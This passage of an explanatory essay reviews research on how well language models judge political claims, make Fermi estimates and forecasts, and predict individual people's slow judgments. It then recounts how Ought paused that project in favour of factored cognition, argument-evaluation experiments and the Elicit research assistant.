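Language models now have far more pre-training than the ones Ought could use, so we can ask whether more pre-training was what the project needed. The answer depends on how well models can judge whether a statement is true and how well they can predict what Alice will say about it after eight minutes. Most of the recent research is about judging truth.

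DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 language models on about 6,000 PolitiFact claims, asking each model to choose one of the six ratings or say that it lacked information. They scored the models by macro F1, which gives each rating equal weight and measures how well a model finds the claims that deserve a rating without applying it to others. A perfect score is 1. Standard models without search scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Built-in reasoning did not help consistently. The models that improved gained 0.06 on average, and one Gemini model scored 0.03 lower. Search added 0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.35 for its smaller version, but Google's Gemini models scored lower with search and hardly ever cited a web page.

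The gain from search is hard to interpret because the two GPT models linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 44% and 46% of their answers. They may often have found the verdict instead of weighing the evidence, and Ought's volunteers may have done the same. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o scored as high as 0.90, but the summaries included the verdicts, so that result is mainly evidence that a model can find a rating in a text and repeat it.

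The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, and the six-point scale is harder than Ought's choice between true and false. DeVerna and colleagues mention that Emma Hoes and colleagues reported nearly 70% accuracy in 2023 for the much older GPT-3 when they reduced PolitiFact's ratings to true and false. This result doesn't show that GPT-3 did better than the pilot's judges, who reached 65% with a search engine. Half the pilot's statements were true, while in a set that is 70% false, a model can be right 70% of the time by calling everything false.

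Forecasting contests provide more recent evidence, and models can't have memorised the outcomes of events that haven't happened yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about a different test, which compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

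The PolitiFact task was similar to evaluating evidence about an uncertain event, so these results suggest the best current systems could judge many of its statements at least as well as Ought's volunteers. A direct test would still be better, because forecasting questions are about the future and PolitiFact's claims are mostly about the past and present.

For Fermi estimates, the available tests used weaker models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 529 questions to 15 downloadable models, most of them small, with reasoning modes switched off. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the correct one on only 12% to 34% of the questions, and off by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63%. Ought's comparisons can require more precision than this. In the question about quarters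 and Canada, the threshold was 2.8 times the real value.

Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%, because a model tends to make the same mistake on a question every time. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. If people shared those errors, a model's wrong estimate could be a good prediction of Alice's, but Fortuna and Bertalanič did not compare the models with people.

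Ought also wanted models that "know what they know", and small models have done badly at this. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranges that should contain the answer to a Fermi question with a given probability. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time. Asking GPT-4o mini for 99% ranges instead of 90% ranges barely raised how often they contained the answer, from 63% to 64%.

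The researchers corrected this by checking the ranges against 500 questions with known answers and widening them based on the errors. Afterwards, the 99% ranges contained the answer about 99% of the time. But the method's guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the ones used for the correction, so it doesn't apply in the unfamiliar situations where Ought wanted calibration to hold.

### Knowing the answer and knowing the person

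A model that has the right answer can still predict a person's judgment badly. A model that looks up the weight of a quarter and the size of Canada can assign a probability of nearly 100% to the statement about them. Suppose Bob overestimates both and ends at 20%. Predicting 100% for Bob gives a squared error of 0.64, while an uninformed prediction of 50% gives 0.09. To predict Bob's judgment well, a model needs evidence that people often misjudge the weight of coins, and preferably that Bob does.

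In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured how well language models predict this kind of individual difference. They used four public datasets of surveys and experiments in which models had predicted specific people's answers from descriptions of those people. They first divided each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In one dataset, 2,057 people had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let the researchers divide the deviations further. The examples in the table apply these categories to Ought's judges.

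| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person's usual tendency | 6.4% | Bob gives higher probabilities than most people to nearly everything |
| A person's response to a particular question | 54.8% | Carol is a marine biologist and knows what whales weigh |
| Noise | 38.8% | Alice would answer differently next month |

The language model recovered about a third of the usual tendency but only a tenth of the much larger part that is specific to a question. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of that part. In all four datasets, the average of other people's answers was a more accurate prediction than the language model's, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on scales of 0 to 100. More detailed descriptions of a person helped only a little. In another of the datasets, GPT-4.1's predicted deviations accounted for 2.2% of the variance in the real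 ones when it had only a person's demographic details, and 4.4% when it had their full survey record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than GPT-4.1 with that record.

This resembles what happened in 2018, when one of the two best models, the hierarchical regression, ignored who was answering. Evans and colleagues couldn't tell individual differences from noise. Ahn and colleagues could, and they found that most of what the language model missed was stable from one occasion to the next. The 58% also suggests how useful the judge's own first guess could be, although an answer from four weeks earlier is not a quick guess, and most of the questions were unlike Ought's.

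In the same study, the average of the language model's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the average human answer across 133 questions in one dataset. A model could therefore estimate from the text which questions will get high or low answers before anyone has answered them, although a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimates are close. Text features were supposed to provide this information in 2018. Models can now predict the average answer to a new question, at least for surveys and experiments.

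Training on human data can bring the distribution of a model's predictions closer to that of people's answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. On experiments it had not seen, the best model predicted distributions 26% closer to the human ones than the same model did without the training. The dataset is roughly the scale Evans and colleagues had in mind, but it has only 5,998 questions and they wanted millions. When Ahn and colleagues checked this fine-tuned model's predictions person by person, the predicted deviations accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the real ones. In two other datasets, fine-tuned models matched the average answers no more closely than the original models did, and were worse at predicting how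 a person would respond to a particular question.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent model, Chiron, trained specifically to predict individuals. The researchers gave it some of a person's questionnaire answers or writing and had it predict other answers. Its mean accuracy across 29 areas of behaviour was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for general-purpose language models. This clear improvement extended to areas that the researchers had left out of the prediction training. But the accuracy figures reflect both knowledge of people in general and knowledge of one person. If 60% of people choose the same option, we can be right 60% of the time by always predicting that option, without knowing anything about Alice.

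None of this research covers Ought's third task, predicting how useful a researcher will find a paper. The closest evidence comes from Ahn and colleagues' study, in which the language model did much better on ten questions about which policies people supported than on the other 29 questions in the comparison. It recovered 13.4% of the variance in answers to the policy questions and 0.4% for the rest, even though people's answers were about equally stable in both groups. A person's other survey answers may reveal more about their politics than about the other subjects. A researcher's publications might likewise reveal a lot about which papers they find useful, and a model can read both those and the new paper. That makes the task more promising than it was in 2018, but someone would have to collect the ratings.

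### Why the 2018 data would give a false result

The simplest test would be to give Ought's questions to a current model, but its training data may have included the answers, which would contaminate the results. PolitiFact published its verdicts on these claims years ago. Ought also published the volunteers' judgments with the questions on GitHub, so the web text used to train a model may include the numbers it is supposed to predict.

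In the published PolitiFact scores, the clairvoyant model that allowed for the judges' average doubt had an error about 9% lower than the best real model's. A language model that had only memorised the verdicts could therefore match the clairvoyant model and seem to have learned from the text. Memorising the volunteers' judgments would be a bigger problem, because it could reduce the error almost to zero.

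Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to measure this kind of leak. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model to judge 2,554 fact-checked claims without any evidence, then replaced the names in each claim with placeholders and asked again. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, the score a model would get by calling every claim false. But the share of true claims that the model recognised fell from 42% to 13%, which the researchers took as a sign that it had been recalling outcomes. The drop is not conclusive, because removing the names also removes much of the meaning. One claim became "[GPE_1] has developed a new vaccine to fight [PERSON_1]", which nobody could check. As further evidence, the researchers cite a model whose training ended before the events, for which the results moved the opposite way.

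They also found that search can leak answers. When a model could use only evidence published by the date of the claim, it was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% when it could also use later evidence. They attributed 3.1 points of that difference to hindsight. The rest arose because they couldn't date many pages and had to leave them out of the earlier evidence.

Using recent claims reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't always eliminate it. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) describes four claims from fact-checks published in the last quarter of 2025, after the training of the six models in the study had ended. All six models still showed strong signs of contamination on these claims because the claims were about older facts. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) addressed this problem in one part of its test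 by using the date of the event instead of the date of the article, and keeping only claims about events that happened after every tested model's training had ended.

A study of slow judgments could be less strict. The model's training data can include Canada's area, because the model should use that kind of information to predict people's answers. The data must not include a verdict on the statement being judged or anyone's recorded judgment of it.

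### How to run the experiment again

A new experiment could use political statements from the past few days that no fact-checker has assessed yet. Neither the judges nor a model with a search tool could then find a verdict, as long as they finished before it was published. Even statements that never got a verdict would be usable, because the target is the judge's answer. For the Fermi task, Ought's script could generate new comparisons, preferably with some new quantities. The researchers would have to keep the human answers private until the models had made their predictions.

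Suppose 200 people each judge 50 of 500 political statements. Each statement would have 20 judges on average, compared with 1.5 in Ought's data, and each person would answer enough questions for differences in skill to begin to show. With Ought's limit of eight minutes per judgment, this would take at most 1,333 hours. The site should record each person's answer at the end of each time budget and how long they actually spent, since people often stop early. It should also log their searches. Judges can now paste a statement into a chatbot, and if many did, the experiment would partly measure how well one language model predicts another.

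Ought drew its test cases at random. To test what a model can learn from text, the researchers would instead need to hold back every judgment of, say, 100 statements. They could then give the model more information in stages and compare it with a suitable baseline at each stage.

| What the model gets | What it has to beat |
|---|---|
| The text of the statement | Always predicting 50% |
| The text and other people's slow judgments | The average of those judgments |
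| The text and the judge's answers to other questions | The same model with only the text |
| The text and the judge's fast judgment | Copying the fast judgment |

The last comparison is closest to Evans's original idea, and it is a harder test than beating a constant guess. In Evans's invented example, Alice's 20-second guesses on the four statements were 50%, 50%, 50% and 0%, and her final answers were 0%, 100%, 20% and 0%. Copying the guesses gives a mean squared error of 0.148, while always predicting 50% gives 0.210. All of the improvement comes from the statement about Sharia law, on which Alice never changed her mind. A model that scored 0.150 would look impressive next to the constant guess but would have learned nothing useful about when to trust Alice's first answer. A fair summary of its performance would be:

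improvement = 1 − (model's error / error from copying)

This is zero for a model that does no better than copying, and negative for one that does worse.

For calibration, a model should predict how likely the judge is to choose each of the 20 probabilities on Ought's form, instead of predicting a single number. If it gave the judge's actual answer a probability of *P*, its penalty would be −log₂ *P*. A model that gave all 20 answers equal probability would always have a penalty of 4.3. If Alice is certain to end at one extreme or the other, a model that gives each extreme a 50% chance has a penalty of 1. Mean squared error would score that model the same as one that confidently predicts Alice will stay at 50%.

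That penalty also depends on accuracy, so the researchers should check calibration separately by counting how often slow judgments fall within the model's 90% ranges. They should do this for subjects in the training data and for a subject missing from it, such as health claims for a model trained on claims about the economy. If the model handles uncertainty as Ought wanted, its ranges will be wider on the missing subject and still contain about 90% of the slow judgments.

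Finally, the model should give its own probability that each statement is true, separately from its prediction of the judge's answer. Once a fact-checker publishes a verdict, the researchers can score both. The most informative statements will be those that the model judges correctly and most people get wrong, because a model that predicts everyone will share its opinion will make large errors on them.

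## Why did Ought pause the project and concentrate on factored cognition?

Ought paused the project because its small team had spent a lot of time on it and learned little. Even a better dataset of Fermi estimates and political claims would have been a stand-in for the data Ought wanted. It expected to get that data from factored cognition, which was already its main project.

### The July 2018 review

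In its July 2018 update, Ought described the project as "a large amount of labor for relatively little scientific gain". Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, had alone spent about 400 hours on it, or ten full working weeks. Ought was then advertising four kinds of full-time job and had not yet filled any of them. If ThinkAgain's volunteers had used every time budget in full, all the judgments in the main dataset would have taken them about 790 hours, so Stuhlmüller spent at least half as long on the project as they spent answering its questions.

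Carey surveyed the other team members about what had gone wrong, and Ought announced two changes for its next academic collaboration. When new collaborators joined, they would discuss the project's goals and its place in Ought's wider plans in more depth. The team would also decide explicitly every month whether to continue, change course or cancel.

Deciding each month whether to continue might have saved some of those 400 hours. The team could have seen from the site's records, without training a model, that many judges left after a few questions. By May 2018, Stuhlmüller was telling audiences that the team found it hard to make non-trivial predictions from the data.

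Ought doesn't seem to have paused the project for lack of money. Open Philanthropy had just made its grant, and Ought said it was short of people and not actively seeking donations.

### The trouble with a stand-in

Ought still considered the machine-learning problem important but planned to wait until it could study it with data from factored cognition, because automating the small pieces of reasoning in that project had always been a key long-term goal. Solutions developed with other data, such as probability judgments about Fermi questions and PolitiFact claims, might not carry over to factored cognition.

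A model that could predict very accurately how people revise their estimates about whales and driving distances over four minutes might have learned that confident first guesses rarely change. In factored cognition, a person often has to decide what to ask somebody else, so the model would have to predict the text of a question. Knowing how probabilities change over four minutes might not help with that at all.

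Ought had known about this risk from the start, since it described the project as a simplified test domain. By July 2018 it also knew how much labour the project took. Evans and colleagues had just given advice on building a better dataset, but following it would have taken more labour without removing the risk.

But waiting also had a drawback, because the data Ought wanted to wait for did not exist. In the same update, Ought reported that it had tried factored cognition only in informal tests with one user at a time. The pause therefore had no clear end date, and resuming the project depended on the success of factored cognition, which was also uncertain.

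### Factored cognition came first

Ought was already working on factored cognition when it paused the prediction project. In March 2018, four months before the pause, it published a review of the technical background to factored cognition, with a taxonomy of ways to divide up thinking. It then built two prototypes, a web app called Mosaic and a command-line program called Patchwork. By May, Stuhlmüller was presenting factored cognition as Ought's main project, and Evans was on Ought's board.

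The grant from that month fits this order of priorities. Open Philanthropy gave the money for general support, but it expected Ought to begin with conceptual research and prototypes for "decomposing and automating deliberation". That describes factored cognition, although the grant page does not use the term. The page does not mention slow judgments.

Factored cognition and predicting slow judgments were parts of the same plan, in which the first would make reasoning explicit enough for a machine to learn from and the second would handle the learning. In the spring of 2018, Stuhlmüller considered anything beyond basic automation out of scope for Ought for the time being, which left the slow-judgment project somewhat isolated.

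### A question split into pieces

Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question, but can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you see its answer immediately. You could answer much harder questions this way than alone. If each copy had 100 assistants of its own, you could presumably answer even harder questions, and Ought wanted to know which ones you still couldn't answer.

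When real people do factored cognition, each person works in a "workspace", a page that shows a single question. They can reply to it, write notes, or ask sub-questions, each of which goes to someone else. The table shows one way to split up the earlier question of whether the weight of $600 in quarters times the area of Canada is below 328 million. In this example, people can look things up.

| Person | Question they see | Sub-questions they ask | Reply |
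|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | The whole comparison | What do $600 in quarters weigh? How big is Canada? | Yes, because 30 × 3.86 million is about 116 million |
| Bob | What do $600 in quarters weigh, in pounds? | How many quarters make $600? What does a quarter weigh? | 30 pounds |
| Carol | How big is Canada, in square miles? | None | 3.86 million |
| Dan | How many quarters make $600? | None | 2,400 |
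| Erin | What does a quarter weigh? | None | 5.67 g |

Erin doesn't know that the question is about $600, and Bob doesn't know that it involves Canada. Everything that contributes to the final answer is written in a question or a reply, so another person or a model can check or copy each step.

One person could easily do this example alone. Ought was more interested in questions that nobody can answer in 15 minutes, such as a problem from the middle of a maths textbook. A student normally reaches that problem after weeks of exercises that build the necessary concepts. A group of people who each work on it for 15 minutes would have to write all that understanding down.

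### Where predicted judgments would fit

The number of people needed rises very quickly with each layer of assistants. If everyone spends 15 minutes and asks 100 sub-questions, one layer takes 25 hours, two take about 2,500, and three take about 250,000, or 125 years of full-time work. The scheme is therefore practical only if machines do most of the work.

The simplest kind of automation is reusing old answers. If someone has already worked out how many quarters make $600, the system can store the answer so that nobody has to work it out again. The next step is to imitate people on new but similar questions, such as how many dimes make $45. A model then has to estimate whether its prediction of a person's answer is good enough, and leave the question to a person if it isn't.

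Ought wanted calibrated predictions because small error rates add up when one answer feeds into another. If an answer depends on 40 automated steps and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, all 40 will be right only 45% of the time. With calibrated predictions, people can handle the cases where the model's confidence is low and leave the rest to the model.

Imitating single steps would still not be enough for the largest trees. If machines did 90% of a million tasks, people would still have to do 100,000. The model would have to replace whole branches, which is very close to the task in the ThinkAgain experiments. Bob's fast judgment is the weight he would guess without asking anyone, and his slow judgment is the reply he gives after hearing from Dan and Erin. A model that predicted the slow judgment accurately would make Dan's and Erin's work unnecessary. The project was meant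 to prepare for this step, called distillation.

### Learning how to run the experiments

In the second half of 2018, Ought began to test factored cognition with groups. It ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, the participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

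A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so participants finished only a few questions. Ought concluded that strict time limits made people frantic and that it would be better to limit how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", people with full background information and unlimited time who answer the less interesting sub-questions directly.

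The other experiment, Relay, used a looser arrangement in which each person worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes for the next. Ninety-eight people signed up, made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, and solved four. This result is weak evidence about splitting up work, because some participants could not have solved such puzzles alone even with plenty of time. Participants also sometimes inherited bugs from strangers.

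The two experiments took about 100 hours of participants' time in total. Ought called them exploratory and tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Ought expected people to learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that these questions did not yet test the hardest part of factored cognition.

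### From doing the work to checking it

Until March 2019, Ought asked participants to complete a task, such as listing all the nouns in a sentence, by dividing it into parts. It then asked them to divide up the job of evaluating somebody else's answer, such as deciding whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to the question about nouns.

Ought gave several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku. If an expert or a machine-learning system can already produce good answers, nobody needs to reproduce them from tiny steps. The trees of sub-questions for any interesting task had also become extremely large.

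Another reason concerned training. A recorded human answer gives a model one example to imitate, but if the model can't copy it exactly, training also requires a way to compare its imperfect attempts, which evaluations provide. The same difficulty arises with slow judgments when the answers are more complicated than a probability. Mean squared error can measure the distance between 70% and 80%, but there is no equally simple measure for two essays.

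In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the author of a music review thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other a plausible but wrong one, and the judge could ask them up to six questions. When the experts disagreed about one of those questions, a different judge decided between their replies in the same way. The experts could argue as they liked but could not misquote the review.

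By October 2019, according to Ought, more than 60 people were working on these experiments for a total of over 150 hours a week. At that pace, they would have passed the volunteers' maximum of 790 hours on ThinkAgain in less than six weeks, so human time was less scarce than it had been in 2018.

But Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, even for reading comprehension. It had hoped that good strategies would emerge as participants tried to win, but many of their tactics suited only this game. In one extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over two months without answering the original question. Ought later had the two experts agree to explore only one branch of each tree.

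Its attempts to automate the splitting were also at an early stage. Ought trained GPT-2 on human examples of steps such as dividing the volume of a tiny frog by the volume of a cell to find how many cells the frog has. On examples kept out of training, the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. A system built around the same model answered about 30% of the questions in a public dataset, Complex Web Questions, by breaking them into searches. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising.

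### Judges who could not agree on a single step

Ought next tested much smaller arguments, which experts wrote out in full before any judge saw them. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then supported the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims that were each supported by quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

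Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated the probability that its claim was true. At least four people judged each step. The system accepted the overall claim only if every step passed.

The main analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments. Whether a step passed depended on two settings: which of the judges' probabilities to use, such as the median or one near the lowest, and the minimum that probability had to reach. The table gives results for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

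| What the judges saw | Correct decisions | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Steps of a longer argument | 69% | 91% | 42% |

With the longer arguments, the system accepted 11 claims, ten of which were true, but it rejected 14 true claims. Ought could not tell whether these arguments worked better than the shorter ones. The difference in accuracy is four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with about 50 claims.

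Changing the settings made a large difference. With the median judgment and a minimum of 75%, only 60% of accepted claims were true, and the system accepted a quarter of the true claims. Ought attributed this sensitivity to the settings to disagreement among the judges, who often gave very different probabilities for the same step when shown the same evidence.

The best setting for the longer arguments effectively used the lowest probability that any judge gave. Each argument received about 32 judgments on average, and one very sceptical judge could make it fail. This guards against false claims but makes it hard for true ones to pass. For example, if each step of a sound four-step argument has an 80% chance of passing, the whole argument passes only 41% of the time.

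Some errors came from splitting up the evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which someone who had not read the review could easily take to mean teenagers. The review described immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. The expert on the other side had trouble finding a short quotation that made this clear, because the clues were spread through the text. Similarly, the easiest evidence to find for the claim about Charlie Crist was misleading.

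The new dataset would have had some advantages over ThinkAgain's as training data for predicting judgments. Steps in the longer arguments had an average of 7.5 judgments each, while Fermi questions had an average of 2.6 slow judgments. Every judge explained their answer in words, as Evans, who also worked on this experiment, had recommended with colleagues in 2018. But the new dataset was only about a tenth the size of ThinkAgain's, and Ought used it to study arguments rather than to train a model to predict judgments.

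Ought recommended larger trees, clearer instructions and rebuttals in the experts' own words, but it had already finished this line of experiments at the end of 2019, shortly before it published the results.

### Grants for the new direction

Funding had meanwhile moved to factored cognition too. The Future of Life Institute grant that supported the slow-judgment work ran from 2015 to 2018. The institute then gave Evans and Stuhlmüller another $225,000, almost exactly the amount of the first grant, for work on factored cognition from 2018 to 2021. In 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,000,000 over two years, and in 2020 it recommended a further $1,593,333. It cited factored cognition both times.

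Those two grants made up most of the $3.8 million in donations that Ought announced in 2020. Christiano, whose proposals had inspired much of the work, gave another $900,000. In the announcement, Ought made almost the same case for slow judgments as before. It warned against AI systems that optimise for quick signals such as retweets and video views, and hoped for systems that help people find the answers they would give with more time to think.

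### Forecasting tools and Elicit

Ought's next project was Elicit, which began as a tool for judgmental forecasting, or predicting events such as elections and product launches when there is too little data to rely on a statistical model. People used Elicit to break a question into parts, record their reasons and turn their beliefs into a probability distribution. Ought planned to automate more of this over time, with language models suggesting relevant factors and eventually whole breakdowns of a question.

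Ought chose forecasting partly because so many decisions depend on it. A company considering an advertising campaign, for example, needs to predict its revenue with and without the advertisements. Forecasting also tested the larger aim, because a long-term forecast gives a model no quick feedback to learn from. Ought wanted machines to think as people would "if we knew more, were wiser, and had more time", which is close to the definition of a slow judgment but adds knowledge and wisdom.

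Elicit even collected data similar to the original project's. It kept every version of a person's forecast, so its records would include both Alice's first guess about an election and her estimate a month later. These records would be harder to interpret than ThinkAgain's, because Alice might change her forecast after a candidate withdrew, and not only because she had thought more. No model could be expected to predict the withdrawal from her first guess.

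Ought then moved on from forecasting too. It found that forecasters were often held back by the research behind a forecast, and less often by the tools for expressing one. Elicit became a research assistant that finds academic papers, answers questions about them and summarises their findings. By August 2022, more than 45,000 people had tried it and about 10,000 used it each month.

Ought continued its work on factored cognition after this change, using language models in place of most of the people. In September 2022, it released the Interactive Composition Explorer, a Python library for building programs out of many small language-model tasks. For instance, a program for determining whether a medical trial was double-blind might first check whether each paragraph mentions a placebo. Ought's researchers improved such programs by finding the step that failed and splitting it further or giving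 it more context. On test questions, accuracy at describing a trial's placebo rose from 25% with a simpler program to 65%.

Ought later announced that Elicit, which it had built, had become an independent public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) and had raised $9 million in venture funding.

### The return that did not come

In July 2018 Ought planned to return to predicting slow judgments, using data from factored cognition, but there is no published sign that it did. The project's page lists no output after that month's report, and none of the later updates on Ought's website, which run up to the Elicit spin-off, is about the project. Ought may have made unpublished attempts, but it wrote openly about its disappointing results, so it would probably have mentioned a serious one.

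Ought came closest to returning to the project in 2019, when Evans, Stuhlmüller and William Saunders, who led Ought's machine-learning work, described three projects that outside researchers might take up. According to Ought, one was to train a system to decide when it could rely on a fast distilled model and when it should break the question down, which is slower and takes more computation. Alice's table of estimates from 2017 involved the same choice about when a first guess is good enough.

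By the time Ought had suitable data, its experiments had moved from answering questions to checking arguments, and judges' answers to single steps varied so much that there was no stable slow judgment to predict. Language models then became good enough to do many of the small tasks. A program that uses a model to check whether a paragraph mentions a placebo can be scored against the paper, so scoring it doesn't require a record of what a person would have concluded after eight minutes of reading.
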